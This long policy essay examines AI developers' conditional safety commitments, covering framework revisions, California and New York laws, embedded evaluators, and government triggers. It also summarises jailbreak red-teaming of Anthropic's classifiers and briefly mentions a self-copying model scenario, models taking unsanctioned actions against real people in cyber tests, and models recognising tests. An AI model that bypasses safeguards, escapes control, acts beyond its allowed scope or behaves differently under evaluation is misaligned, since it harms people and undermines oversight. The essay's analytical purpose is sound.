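Version 3.0 made the exception the default for everything beyond Anthropic's firm commitments. Anthropic no longer has to show that rivals are careless before it does less than it recommends. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain in a Risk Report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

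In Lohmann's terms, the exit has become easier to use. METR had wanted a company to declare its own work unsafe, which a company would find very hard to do. Karnofsky now thinks METR's wording is too strong when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. A comparison in a long report is far easier to write than such a declaration. The board and the trust must approve it, which makes the exit somewhat harder to use, but how much harder depends on whether they ever refuse.

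Other developers also tie their standards to each other. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's third framework, unlike its second, allows it to justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. Each provision is reasonable alone, since a company that holds back a model gains little safety if the same help is available elsewhere. Together they can weaken standards over time. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each may add up to 10% to the risk that the other's latest model poses. After eight releases the risk could more than double without either company breaking its rules. Measuring the added risk from a fixed date would prevent this, as OpenAI does when it compares biological help with the tools available in 2021.

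### How well companies keep their promises, and how well they write them

Judging a commitment by its text can be misleading, as research on central banks shows. Many countries have laws that protect their central bank from political interference. In the speech *Central bank independence*, Nagel (2026), the head of Germany's central bank, recounts that early researchers linked such laws to lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. They did find a link in developing countries when they measured independence by how often governments replaced the bank's governor. Nagel concludes that legal independence works only when the bank is independent in practice.

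The most thorough check on whether AI companies keep their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight commitments that sixteen companies made in 2023 and 2024, and breaks them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

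The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right. With eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds, the average could not exceed 20.8%.)

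These figures do not mean that companies kept 53% of their promises, because most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A zero may mean that a company did the work but did not disclose it, which is understandable for security. Some high scores are also weak evidence. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but it would have wanted to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises had changed anyone's behaviour. The promises were also unconditional and mostly easy to keep, so the scores are little evidence of whether a company would delay a launch.

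Stelling and colleagues rated the text of twelve safety frameworks, as they stood in late 2025, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. No company did well by that standard, which the researchers meant to be aspirational, but a framework that combined the best provisions from all twelve would have scored 54%. So most developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. Eight companies appear in both studies:

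| Company | Evidence of keeping White House commitments | Quality of safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The companies rank in almost the same order in both columns. This is mildly reassuring, because a company that made good promises and ignored them would score high in one column and low in the other. But companies earn credit in both studies for publishing documents, so both scores may partly measure the habit of publishing. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from before the company dropped its commitment to pause.

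Individual revisions can be more revealing than averages. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final version of the framework that left the thresholds out. The final version also says that xAI "may" do several things that the draft said it would do, and no longer commits it to outside testing of its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. A draft isn't binding, and the thresholds may have been badly chosen. But if the company gives no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it was fixing a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

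Anthropic has been more open about its lapses. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had not met the full letter of its policy in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the specified autonomy tests with others it thought were better. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. And in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer, because it couldn't predict capabilities well enough. These lapses were minor, and no outsider had forced the company to reveal them. Still, in three of the four cases Anthropic responded by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Each change may have been sensible, but if a company keeps changing its rules to fit what it did, the rules will eventually only describe its practice.

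Anthropic has also kept a narrower promise. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it said it would write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model after it, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had specified what it would write and when, so anyone could check whether it did.

### Rules for changing a commitment

A good revision rule should let developers change a requirement because of what they learn, but not just to avoid meeting it. Four rules are meant to do this at different points.

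The simplest rule is to publish reasons with every change. Anthropic provides a list of changes and, for most versions, a marked-up copy. This rule doesn't prevent any change, and a developer can usually find a respectable reason for what it wants to do. The rule is more useful if the developer must also say what it has learned since it wrote the old requirement, and what finding would bring that requirement back. Anthropic could have cited its experience of the gray zone as something it had learned since, but could hardly have said the same of its argument that rivals would not stop.

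If a developer had to give 90 days' notice before weakening a requirement, it could rarely apply the weaker version to the model that prompted the change. Anthropic's narrower security standard of May 2025 would have taken effect in August, after Opus 4 was released. Version 3.0 would have taken effect on 25 May 2026, so Anthropic would have had to judge Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April, against its old threshold for automated research. Critics could also have objected before the decision was final. But a developer might have to keep a harmful rule for three months, so it would need a faster route for emergencies.

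Outside approval comes closest to Lohmann's arrangement, because the person who wants the exception has to persuade someone else. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the board approved changes and the company consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust about them. Giving the trust a veto over any change that weakened a requirement would have gone further. An approver with no stake in the launch would find it easier to tell whether a change reflected new knowledge or the temptation to launch, but might not understand the technical case, and could become so cautious that bad rules stayed in place. Debelle and Fischer describe a division of labour at New Zealand's central bank that would limit this danger. The bank has no say over its goal, which is set by a contract with the government, but it chooses how to reach that goal. A developer could similarly be free to replace one security control with another,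 and need approval only to change which thieves its security must stop.

The most precise remedy is to forbid a developer from weakening its requirements for a model already under test. This rule applies when the temptation to weaken them is strongest, and it leaves the developer free to improve its policy for later models. But leading developers nearly always have some model under test, so the rule has to apply to each model separately, from a recorded start date. A developer that expects a model to trigger a requirement could also loosen it before testing begins. Version 3.0 was partly such a change. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years models would have capabilities likely to cross the higher thresholds, and the company revised the policy before that happened. Only a very long notice period, or an approver willing to say no, would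 have made much difference.

These rules work best together. Publishing reasons gives an outside approver something to judge, a notice period gives others time to respond, and the ban on changes during testing protects the decision most exposed to pressure. A developer that imposes all of them on itself can still repeal them, but repeal would be conspicuous and would probably damage trust in the developer more than quietly editing a threshold would. To rule out repeal, it would have to give someone else the power to enforce the rules.

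## Laws, outside checks and conditional commitments by governments

Since 2025, several legislatures have begun to require the largest developers to write safety frameworks and follow them, but they mostly let the developers decide what to promise.

A law can make companies write their own if-then commitments and keep them. The newsletter Transformer explained the appeal of this approach in 2024. Companies under competitive pressure will ignore voluntary commitments, and governments that write the commitments themselves have to choose triggers and safeguards before anyone knows enough to choose well. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made companies do this. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which does something similar.

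### Three sets of rules

SB 53 puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, have annual revenue above $500 million. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires each of them to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, what safeguards follow from its assessments, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. With each new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

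New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The *Transparency requirements* in New York's General Business Law add that a framework must describe the company's methods "in detail". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says that a new state office will receive reports from developers and may add reporting and publication requirements. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Section 1428 of the same New York law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety.

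The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the binding duties in the EU's AI Act, while those that don't sign must show this another way. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, signatories must define tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. They must also estimate when their models might pass the highest tier.

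| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Open to signatories since July 2025 |
| What the developer must publish | Its framework, and a risk summary with each new model | The same | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk; the EU's AI Office gets the full framework |
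| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
| How it may change the framework | Yearly review; it must publish and justify a material change within 30 days | The same | Yearly assessment; it must log each change with reasons |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

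The two state laws make it illegal for a developer to break its framework, but neither requires the framework to contain a particular threshold or a promise to pause. A framework that lets a company's executives decide case by case would probably satisfy California's wording. The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a researcher has to read each company's framework to learn which findings matter, and the company can rewrite it.

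California's rule on changes is also weaker than the 90 days' notice discussed above, because it lets developers publish a change up to 30 days after making it. Anthropic could still narrow a security standard eight days before having to meet it, as it did in May 2025, if it published the new version with a justification. Section 22757.12 doesn't specify which version binds the developer between the change and its publication.

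A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework can still violate the duty to follow it. To find a violation, a court would first have to decide what the framework meant, which was the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

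#### Whether the fines are large enough

Section 22757.15 of the California code allows only the state's Attorney General to sue for the fine, and section 1427 of New York's law likewise leaves fines for breaking a framework to its attorney general. The smallest company with these duties earns $1 million in less than a day.

If a 27-day delay, like Astra's, cost a developer a tenth of its revenue for those days, a developer earning $10 billion a year would lose about $74 million by keeping its promise. That is far more than a single fine in either state. The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be $300 million, so the expected fine would exceed the loss from the delay if the developer thought it had more than about a 25% chance of paying the maximum. But the EU fine is for breaching the AI Act, so a regulator would have to show more than that the developer departed from its own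 framework.

The deterrent in the two states is somewhat stronger than these sums alone, because a developer may commit several violations and a lawsuit would damage its reputation. But the fines are too small to make a developer keep a promise that means months of delay. They are better suited to enforcing duties that are easy to meet, such as publishing test results on time.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

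An attorney general can act only on violations they know about, and the company holds most of the evidence. California's law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to use any. Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires this.

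The two leading developers have meanwhile agreed to give outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

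These differences matter when someone must decide whether a model meets a trigger. An evaluator with a fixed scope may be unable to investigate a problem that extends into another part of the company. A report that OpenAI delayed by a month would have come too late to affect the release of Astra.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison describes their access better than their power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, while METR is a nonprofit whose influence depends on what it publishes and whether anyone acts on it. Still, evaluators with this access could record borderline cases in which a developer decided to launch. They could also tell whether the developer's account of its compliance was accurate, which an attorney general would need to know.

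### Thresholds shared between laboratories

A law like California's puts the developer with the most precise wording at a disadvantage. Shared thresholds would remove that disadvantage and let one study inform several companies' decisions.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a developer's threshold. They want governments to have the power to harmonise, verify and enforce developers' commitments. The 32-step cyberattack test that Anterola and colleagues propose could serve as a shared trigger.

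California and New York already require a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If the main laboratories agreed on a cyber trigger, each would have to explain in its framework how it used that trigger, and an attorney general could hold the laboratory to that explanation. The laws would not force a laboratory to adopt the trigger, though, so this would only partly answer Anthropic's argument that rivals would not stop.

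Companies negotiating a shared threshold may also settle on whatever the least cautious of them will accept. And if the shared test has a flaw, every company will miss the same dangerous model. Both problems are smaller if the shared threshold is a minimum and each company keeps any stricter triggers of its own.

### Mapping findings to government responses

The laws described so far bind developers, but a government could also say in advance what it will do itself. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" for AI policy that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to "candidate policy responses", as quoted in Transformer. The conditions could be specific model capabilities or specific demonstrated harms.

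Such a map would help researchers even if nobody had to follow it. Suppose it paired "novices with a model complete the difficult laboratory stages of a biological attack" with "require identity checks for access". A research team could ask officials what success rate they had in mind and design a trial around the answer. But the map would list only options, not commitments, unless it also named an official who had to act and set a deadline.

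In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. They advise lawmakers to start from the outcome a policy is meant to achieve, and to plan for replacing the metric itself as well as updating the number. Computing power could become a poor measure of which models are dangerous, because better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less of it. The Bank of England had a similar problem when it used unemployment as its metric.

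SB 53 partly follows this advice. Section 22757.14 of the California code requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department cannot make these changes itself, and its review covers who falls under the law but not what a developer must do when it finds a dangerous capability.

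#### Anthropic's proposals for rules that get stricter

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it promised to propose regulation that would tighten as risks grew. In June 2026 it published its Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as a roadmap from transparency and independent evaluation to government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthropic wrote the framework (2026) mainly for the US federal government and says in it that it is more confident about some parts than others. According to Quartz (2026), the company also wanted state laws to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its proposal.

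In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the bill would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The California and New York laws use similar figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for. The figures would be hard to apply as a trigger for government action, because no test of a model alone can establish expected harm.

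Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim also argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode shows why the level of a trigger deserves as much attention as its existence, because a government that promises to act at a very high trigger also gives developers grounds to object if it acts on anything less.

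### Has any government bound itself?

No government appears to have committed to a specified action if someone finds a specified dangerous capability in an AI model. Several have rules that come close in some respect.

China's rules have the right form for an if-then commitment. Providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release, and a model that fails should not be released. A recommended national standard sets quantitative criteria across 31 categories of risk. But the assessments mainly cover content, discrimination and reliability, not help with weapons. The Chinese paper recommends that regulators add evaluations for catastrophic risk and require developers to have frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have already published a voluntary model framework, with "yellow lines" for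 early warning and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release.

American and European laws attach automatic consequences to computing power. A developer comes under the American state laws if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not anyone thinks the model is dangerous. This threshold is easy to check, but studies of what the model can do don't affect whether the laws apply.

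The US federal government has relied on voluntary testing. A June 2026 order created a 30-day window in which national security agencies can examine the models most capable of cyberattacks before launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials may have good reason to keep some cyber tests secret, but they could still publish what would follow from a bad result, which is what outside researchers most need to know.

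Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger measure. In September, before any text was public, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Having the power to block a model does not commit the government to using that power, and nobody can tell from the power alone how often the government would use it.

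Governments can also act without announcing a trigger first. In 2026 an export-control directive from the Trump administration led Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Anthropic responded that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process. A published trigger would serve that purpose, because developers would know in advance which result would lead a government to block a model and what evidence could get the block lifted.

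### When waiting for evidence becomes an excuse

Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act on AI too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. If-then commitments are meant to ease it by letting a government agree on a rule now and apply it later.

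In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demands for evidence can delay regulation, and note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries made such demands for that purpose. A high standard of proof also leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. The researchers therefore argue that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals that would help.

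This is a good objection to waiting, and it also applies to a badly written conditional. If no one has to run the test, a developer can avoid the trigger by not running it. If the standard is conclusive proof, ambiguous evidence will never meet it. A well-written trigger avoids both problems by requiring the test and fixing a lower standard in advance. To tell the two motives apart, Transformer suggests asking people who call for more evidence what finding would change their minds, since anyone who can't name one is probably not waiting for evidence.

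Legislation is slow, which is another reason to pass it before the finding. Transformer warned that lawmakers who waited for a trigger might then need another 24 months. Recent laws have been only a little faster. SB 53 took effect 15 months after the SB 1047 veto, and New York's law will take effect about a year and a half after the state legislature first passed it. Astra, by contrast, went from first warning to public release in less than a month.

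### When the danger is not on the list

A trigger can respond only to a danger that somebody has thought of. Mengesha and colleagues use the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country's preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with COVID-19. The UK's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Even when a danger is on the list, disagreement over whether it has crossed a threshold can prevent governments from acting together.

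The researchers propose that governments start planning from the actions they might need to take. For example, a government can imagine a model copying itself to rented computers and ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown. The answers would help in many emergencies that nobody predicted.

The researchers vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, to avoid favouring the most familiar scenarios. This gives eight scenarios for each of four kinds of threat, namely biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. They then rate how much each government capability would help. In a pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions was useful in more scenarios than almost any other capability, but it was seldom decisive. The ability to contain a model already in use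 was decisive in 32% of scenarios. In most cases the government could not have used a capability in time without preparing beforehand.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers rated these themselves, no more than twice each, so the rankings may be unreliable. Even if they are wrong, a government that has promised to contain a dangerous model needs the legal power, staff and technical means to do so before anyone reports one.

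Mengesha and colleagues don't reject if-then commitments, which they think partly avoid the need for prediction, because a government can decide who will act and how without knowing when. The government's triggers can still miss a new danger, but much of what it builds to carry out one response will also work for others. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest the same, since several followed incidents that no capability threshold had covered, and the company could still stop its runs.

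### A promise that the next legislature can repeal

Legislatures cannot bind their successors, so a law that requires action on a future finding lasts only until a later majority repeals it. That majority may be under pressure to repeal it just when the finding arrives. This is the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described, with the added difficulty that an election may have replaced the legislators who passed the law.

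A higher level of government can also override the promise. A House draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the Senate draft would override them too. Federal legislation had largely stalled by late November, but Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton expects that to change the prospects for regulation (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). A study designed around SB 53 might therefore finish under a different law.

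A law is nevertheless much harder to change than a company policy. Anthropic amended its policy three times in three months, while changing a federal law usually requires both chambers of Congress and the president to agree. Lawmakers can also choose what happens if nobody acts. If an agency can block a model, the model is released unless the agency steps in. If the law instead bars any model that meets the trigger until an agency approves it, those who want the release have to persuade the agency. The second rule has a serious drawback when the test gives many false alarms, because a slow agency could hold back harmless models for months.

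The United States already binds bank regulators in this way. Under a 1991 law, once a bank's capital falls to a critical level, which regulators have set at 2% of its assets, its regulator has 90 days to put the bank into receivership or a similar process. The regulator may do something else only if the deposit insurer agrees and the regulator documents why the alternative would work better. Congress could repeal this rule at any time, but until it does, officials can't simply wait and hope the bank recovers.

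An equivalent for AI would need a trigger that officials could measure almost as reliably as a bank's capital. A fixed test of cyber capabilities might come close. Biology has no such test yet, so a law there would work better if it required precautions while it is unclear whether the trigger has been met, and set a date by which the agency must decide whether to keep them.

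## Choosing and planning research around a commitment

When a company or legislature has committed to act on certain findings, researchers know which results will matter. The fullest record of how this affects what they study comes from Anthropic, where Karnofsky credits the company's policy with getting researchers to prioritize classifiers that block dangerous requests.

### The research that Anthropic's policy steered

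The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams, including security and red-teaming, had to greatly increase hiring early on to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 safeguards in time.

The main research result, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), came out in January 2025. The researchers note that they did the work as part of the policy's commitments. They focused on "universal" jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. A novice building a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't check the answers, so one leaked reply matters much less than a method that nearly always works. To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote rules about what to allow and what to block, then had a model generate examples from them. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules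 and retrain.

Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a prototype guarded by classifiers answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so its developers built a better version. The new classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more compute.

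Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part, and on the last two days four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers made attacks slower but not impossible. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government institutes also tested several versions before release. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold that May, it already had safeguards ready to activate.

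The next generation of classifiers needed much less additional compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that screens every exchange with a simple probe of the model's internal activity and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute and a 0.05% rate of refusals of harmless requests. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

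The evidence for lower costs is stronger than the evidence for better protection. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system. If the new system had weaknesses at the same rate, they would have expected to find three or four, but would still have found one or none by chance about one time in eight.

A low refusal rate in one test also didn't settle how strict to be with a more capable model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers tuned to be cautious. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that at launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology questions and handed them to a weaker model. In August Anthropic retuned the classifiers and cut these handovers by about 85%, according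 to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The classifiers also helped with a decision not foreseen in the policy. When Fable 5 returned after the US export controls, it had a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocked the bypass that had prompted those controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

#### How much of this was due to the policy

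Anthropic might have built classifiers even without a commitment, since no developer wants its model linked to a biological attack. But Karnofsky thinks much of the difficulty was coordination, because engineers had to fit the classifiers into working products, and other staff had to handle complaints, grant exemptions and get partner companies to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

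Tests by outsiders fit this account. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, though every system was still vulnerable. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* attributes such gains to targeted investment, not to more capable models. On the same model, testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, a danger that most safety frameworks single out, and about ten minutes to get past those on other harmful topics.

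That difference is also a reason to choose triggers carefully. Karnofsky isn't sure that the biology safeguards deserved all the effort they got, or that strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many.

The security goal worked less well because people at Anthropic disagreed about what it required. Some thought it required preventing even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such employees, and he thinks the company probably met that standard even without its new limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Teams had even less to aim for in preventing theft by states, because RAND had judged that its highest level of security was not yet possible.

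### The complaint that evaluations took too much talent

After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, some people in AI safety argued that if-then commitments had been a serious mistake for the whole field. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research were supposed to supply the "ifs", while people in companies and governments supplied the "thens". According to one critic, this plan took up about 60% of the field's talent and funding and produced neither. The critic would have preferred to warn policymakers directly and push for measures that take effect immediately, such as liability for harm or limits on data centres.

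A METR employee replied that only two or three of its staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another commenter named fourteen who had been involved in the field for years. The METR employee accepted that the original wording was an overstatement, but maintained that few of the fourteen had left such jobs and that Anthropic had hired far more people who had. The critic agreed that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, and later guessed that the policy had directed 15–20% of Anthropic's work.

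METR's defence also includes arguments that don't involve head counts. The same employee said its main aim was to give the world an independent assessment of how dangerous current systems are, which governments could use if they became more willing to act. Another participant pointed out that evaluations came before if-then commitments and have other uses.

Nobody has measured how much talent went where, so the 60% is a guess. The claim that no responses followed is too strong, since developers added safeguards for biology and cyberattacks, and a few months after the complaint OpenAI held back some work on Astra for weeks. But the critics are right about the most disruptive responses. Anthropic promised a long pause but withdrew the promise before any evaluation had clearly triggered it. Evaluations built mainly to trigger that pause then lost much of their purpose, however good they were.

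METR has had to work out what its tests are for. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, its policy director, Painter, describes a team that spent about two years on this question, and says a common answer is that the tests should trigger security requirements. People in a new field often build a test before anyone has agreed how to use it, but the test's value then depends on a commitment that someone else has yet to make.

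### Which decision a time horizon informs

METR's best-known measurement is a good test case. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks such as building a web application, then measure how long a task AI models can complete. They originally found that this "time horizon" was doubling roughly every seven months, according to *The most important graph in AI right now*.

None of the thresholds described so far is a time horizon. The closest was Anthropic's old checkpoint of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, which belonged to a threshold the company has since replaced. Anthropic does use METR's testing more generally. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 cites METR's findings as supporting evidence for the launch rather than as a trigger, and describes them as consistent with Anthropic's own judgement that the model is well below the capability of the company's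 human researchers.

A time horizon is better suited to deciding when to start building a safeguard. Suppose a developer expects to need better security once its models can do 40-hour tasks, and the work will take 18 months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the developer must start when its models can do tasks that take just under seven hours. If it doubles every four months, the developer must start when they can do tasks that take less than two hours. A study could therefore change the schedule by establishing the current doubling time, but not by only confirming that models are improving.

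### Discoveries that no trigger asks for

Some important findings have come from people who were looking for something else. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute changed its evaluation protocols. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although no model had crossed a capability threshold for this.

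If researchers studied only the dangers that existing triggers cover, they would discover others only by accident. The value-of-information calculation doesn't help much in planning exploratory research, because it starts from a list of possible dangers and exploratory research is meant to add to that list. Funders could instead set aside part of their budget for exploratory research and judge it by whether it finds unlisted dangers. A team that finds one can also propose a trigger and a test for it, so that the next study can inform a decision.

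Researchers can also examine the claims behind a developer's risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely, and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient. The report also names ways its assessment could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. A researcher could test directly whether they do. The result might change the assessed level of risk, but Anthropic would still have to decide how to respond.

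### Planning a study backwards from a decision

When a study is meant to inform a decision, the team should start with the decision:

1. Name the decision, the person who will take it, and the date.
2. Write down the default action, which is what that person will do without the study.
3. List the plausible results and the action each would bring.
4. Drop or redesign the study if every result leads to the default action.
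5. Make the study large enough to separate results on either side of the trigger.
6. Deliver the result before the decision.

This can rule out a lot of research. In autumn 2026, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known biological or chemical weapons, and the company already applies the corresponding safeguards. Another trial showing that the model helps novices would therefore change nothing at Anthropic.

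Two other studies might change more. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 below its higher threshold, for novel weapons, partly because the model had weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce experts. If researchers showed that better tools removed those weaknesses, Anthropic would have to reconsider that decision. A more accurate classifier could have an effect sooner, because Anthropic describes its wide margin against cyber jailbreaks as a temporary measure while it reduces false alarms.

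The novice trial might still matter to a government, or to a developer without safeguards. If so, the researchers should plan it around that government's or developer's choices instead of Anthropic's.

#### How many people a trial needs

Suppose such a developer will decide in nine months whether to release a model. Its default is to release it with the present filter. Researchers plan to give some novices the model and others only the internet, and to count how many complete a difficult but harmless laboratory task. They expect 20% of the control group to succeed. The trigger is a rise of 20 percentage points, to 40%. The executive in charge of the launch agrees to this plan:

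| 95% confidence interval for the rise | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 20 points | Release with the present filter |
| Reaches 20 points and excludes zero | Hold the model until a stricter filter withstands red-teaming |
| Includes both zero and 20 points | Release to vetted users only, and decide again within three months |

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

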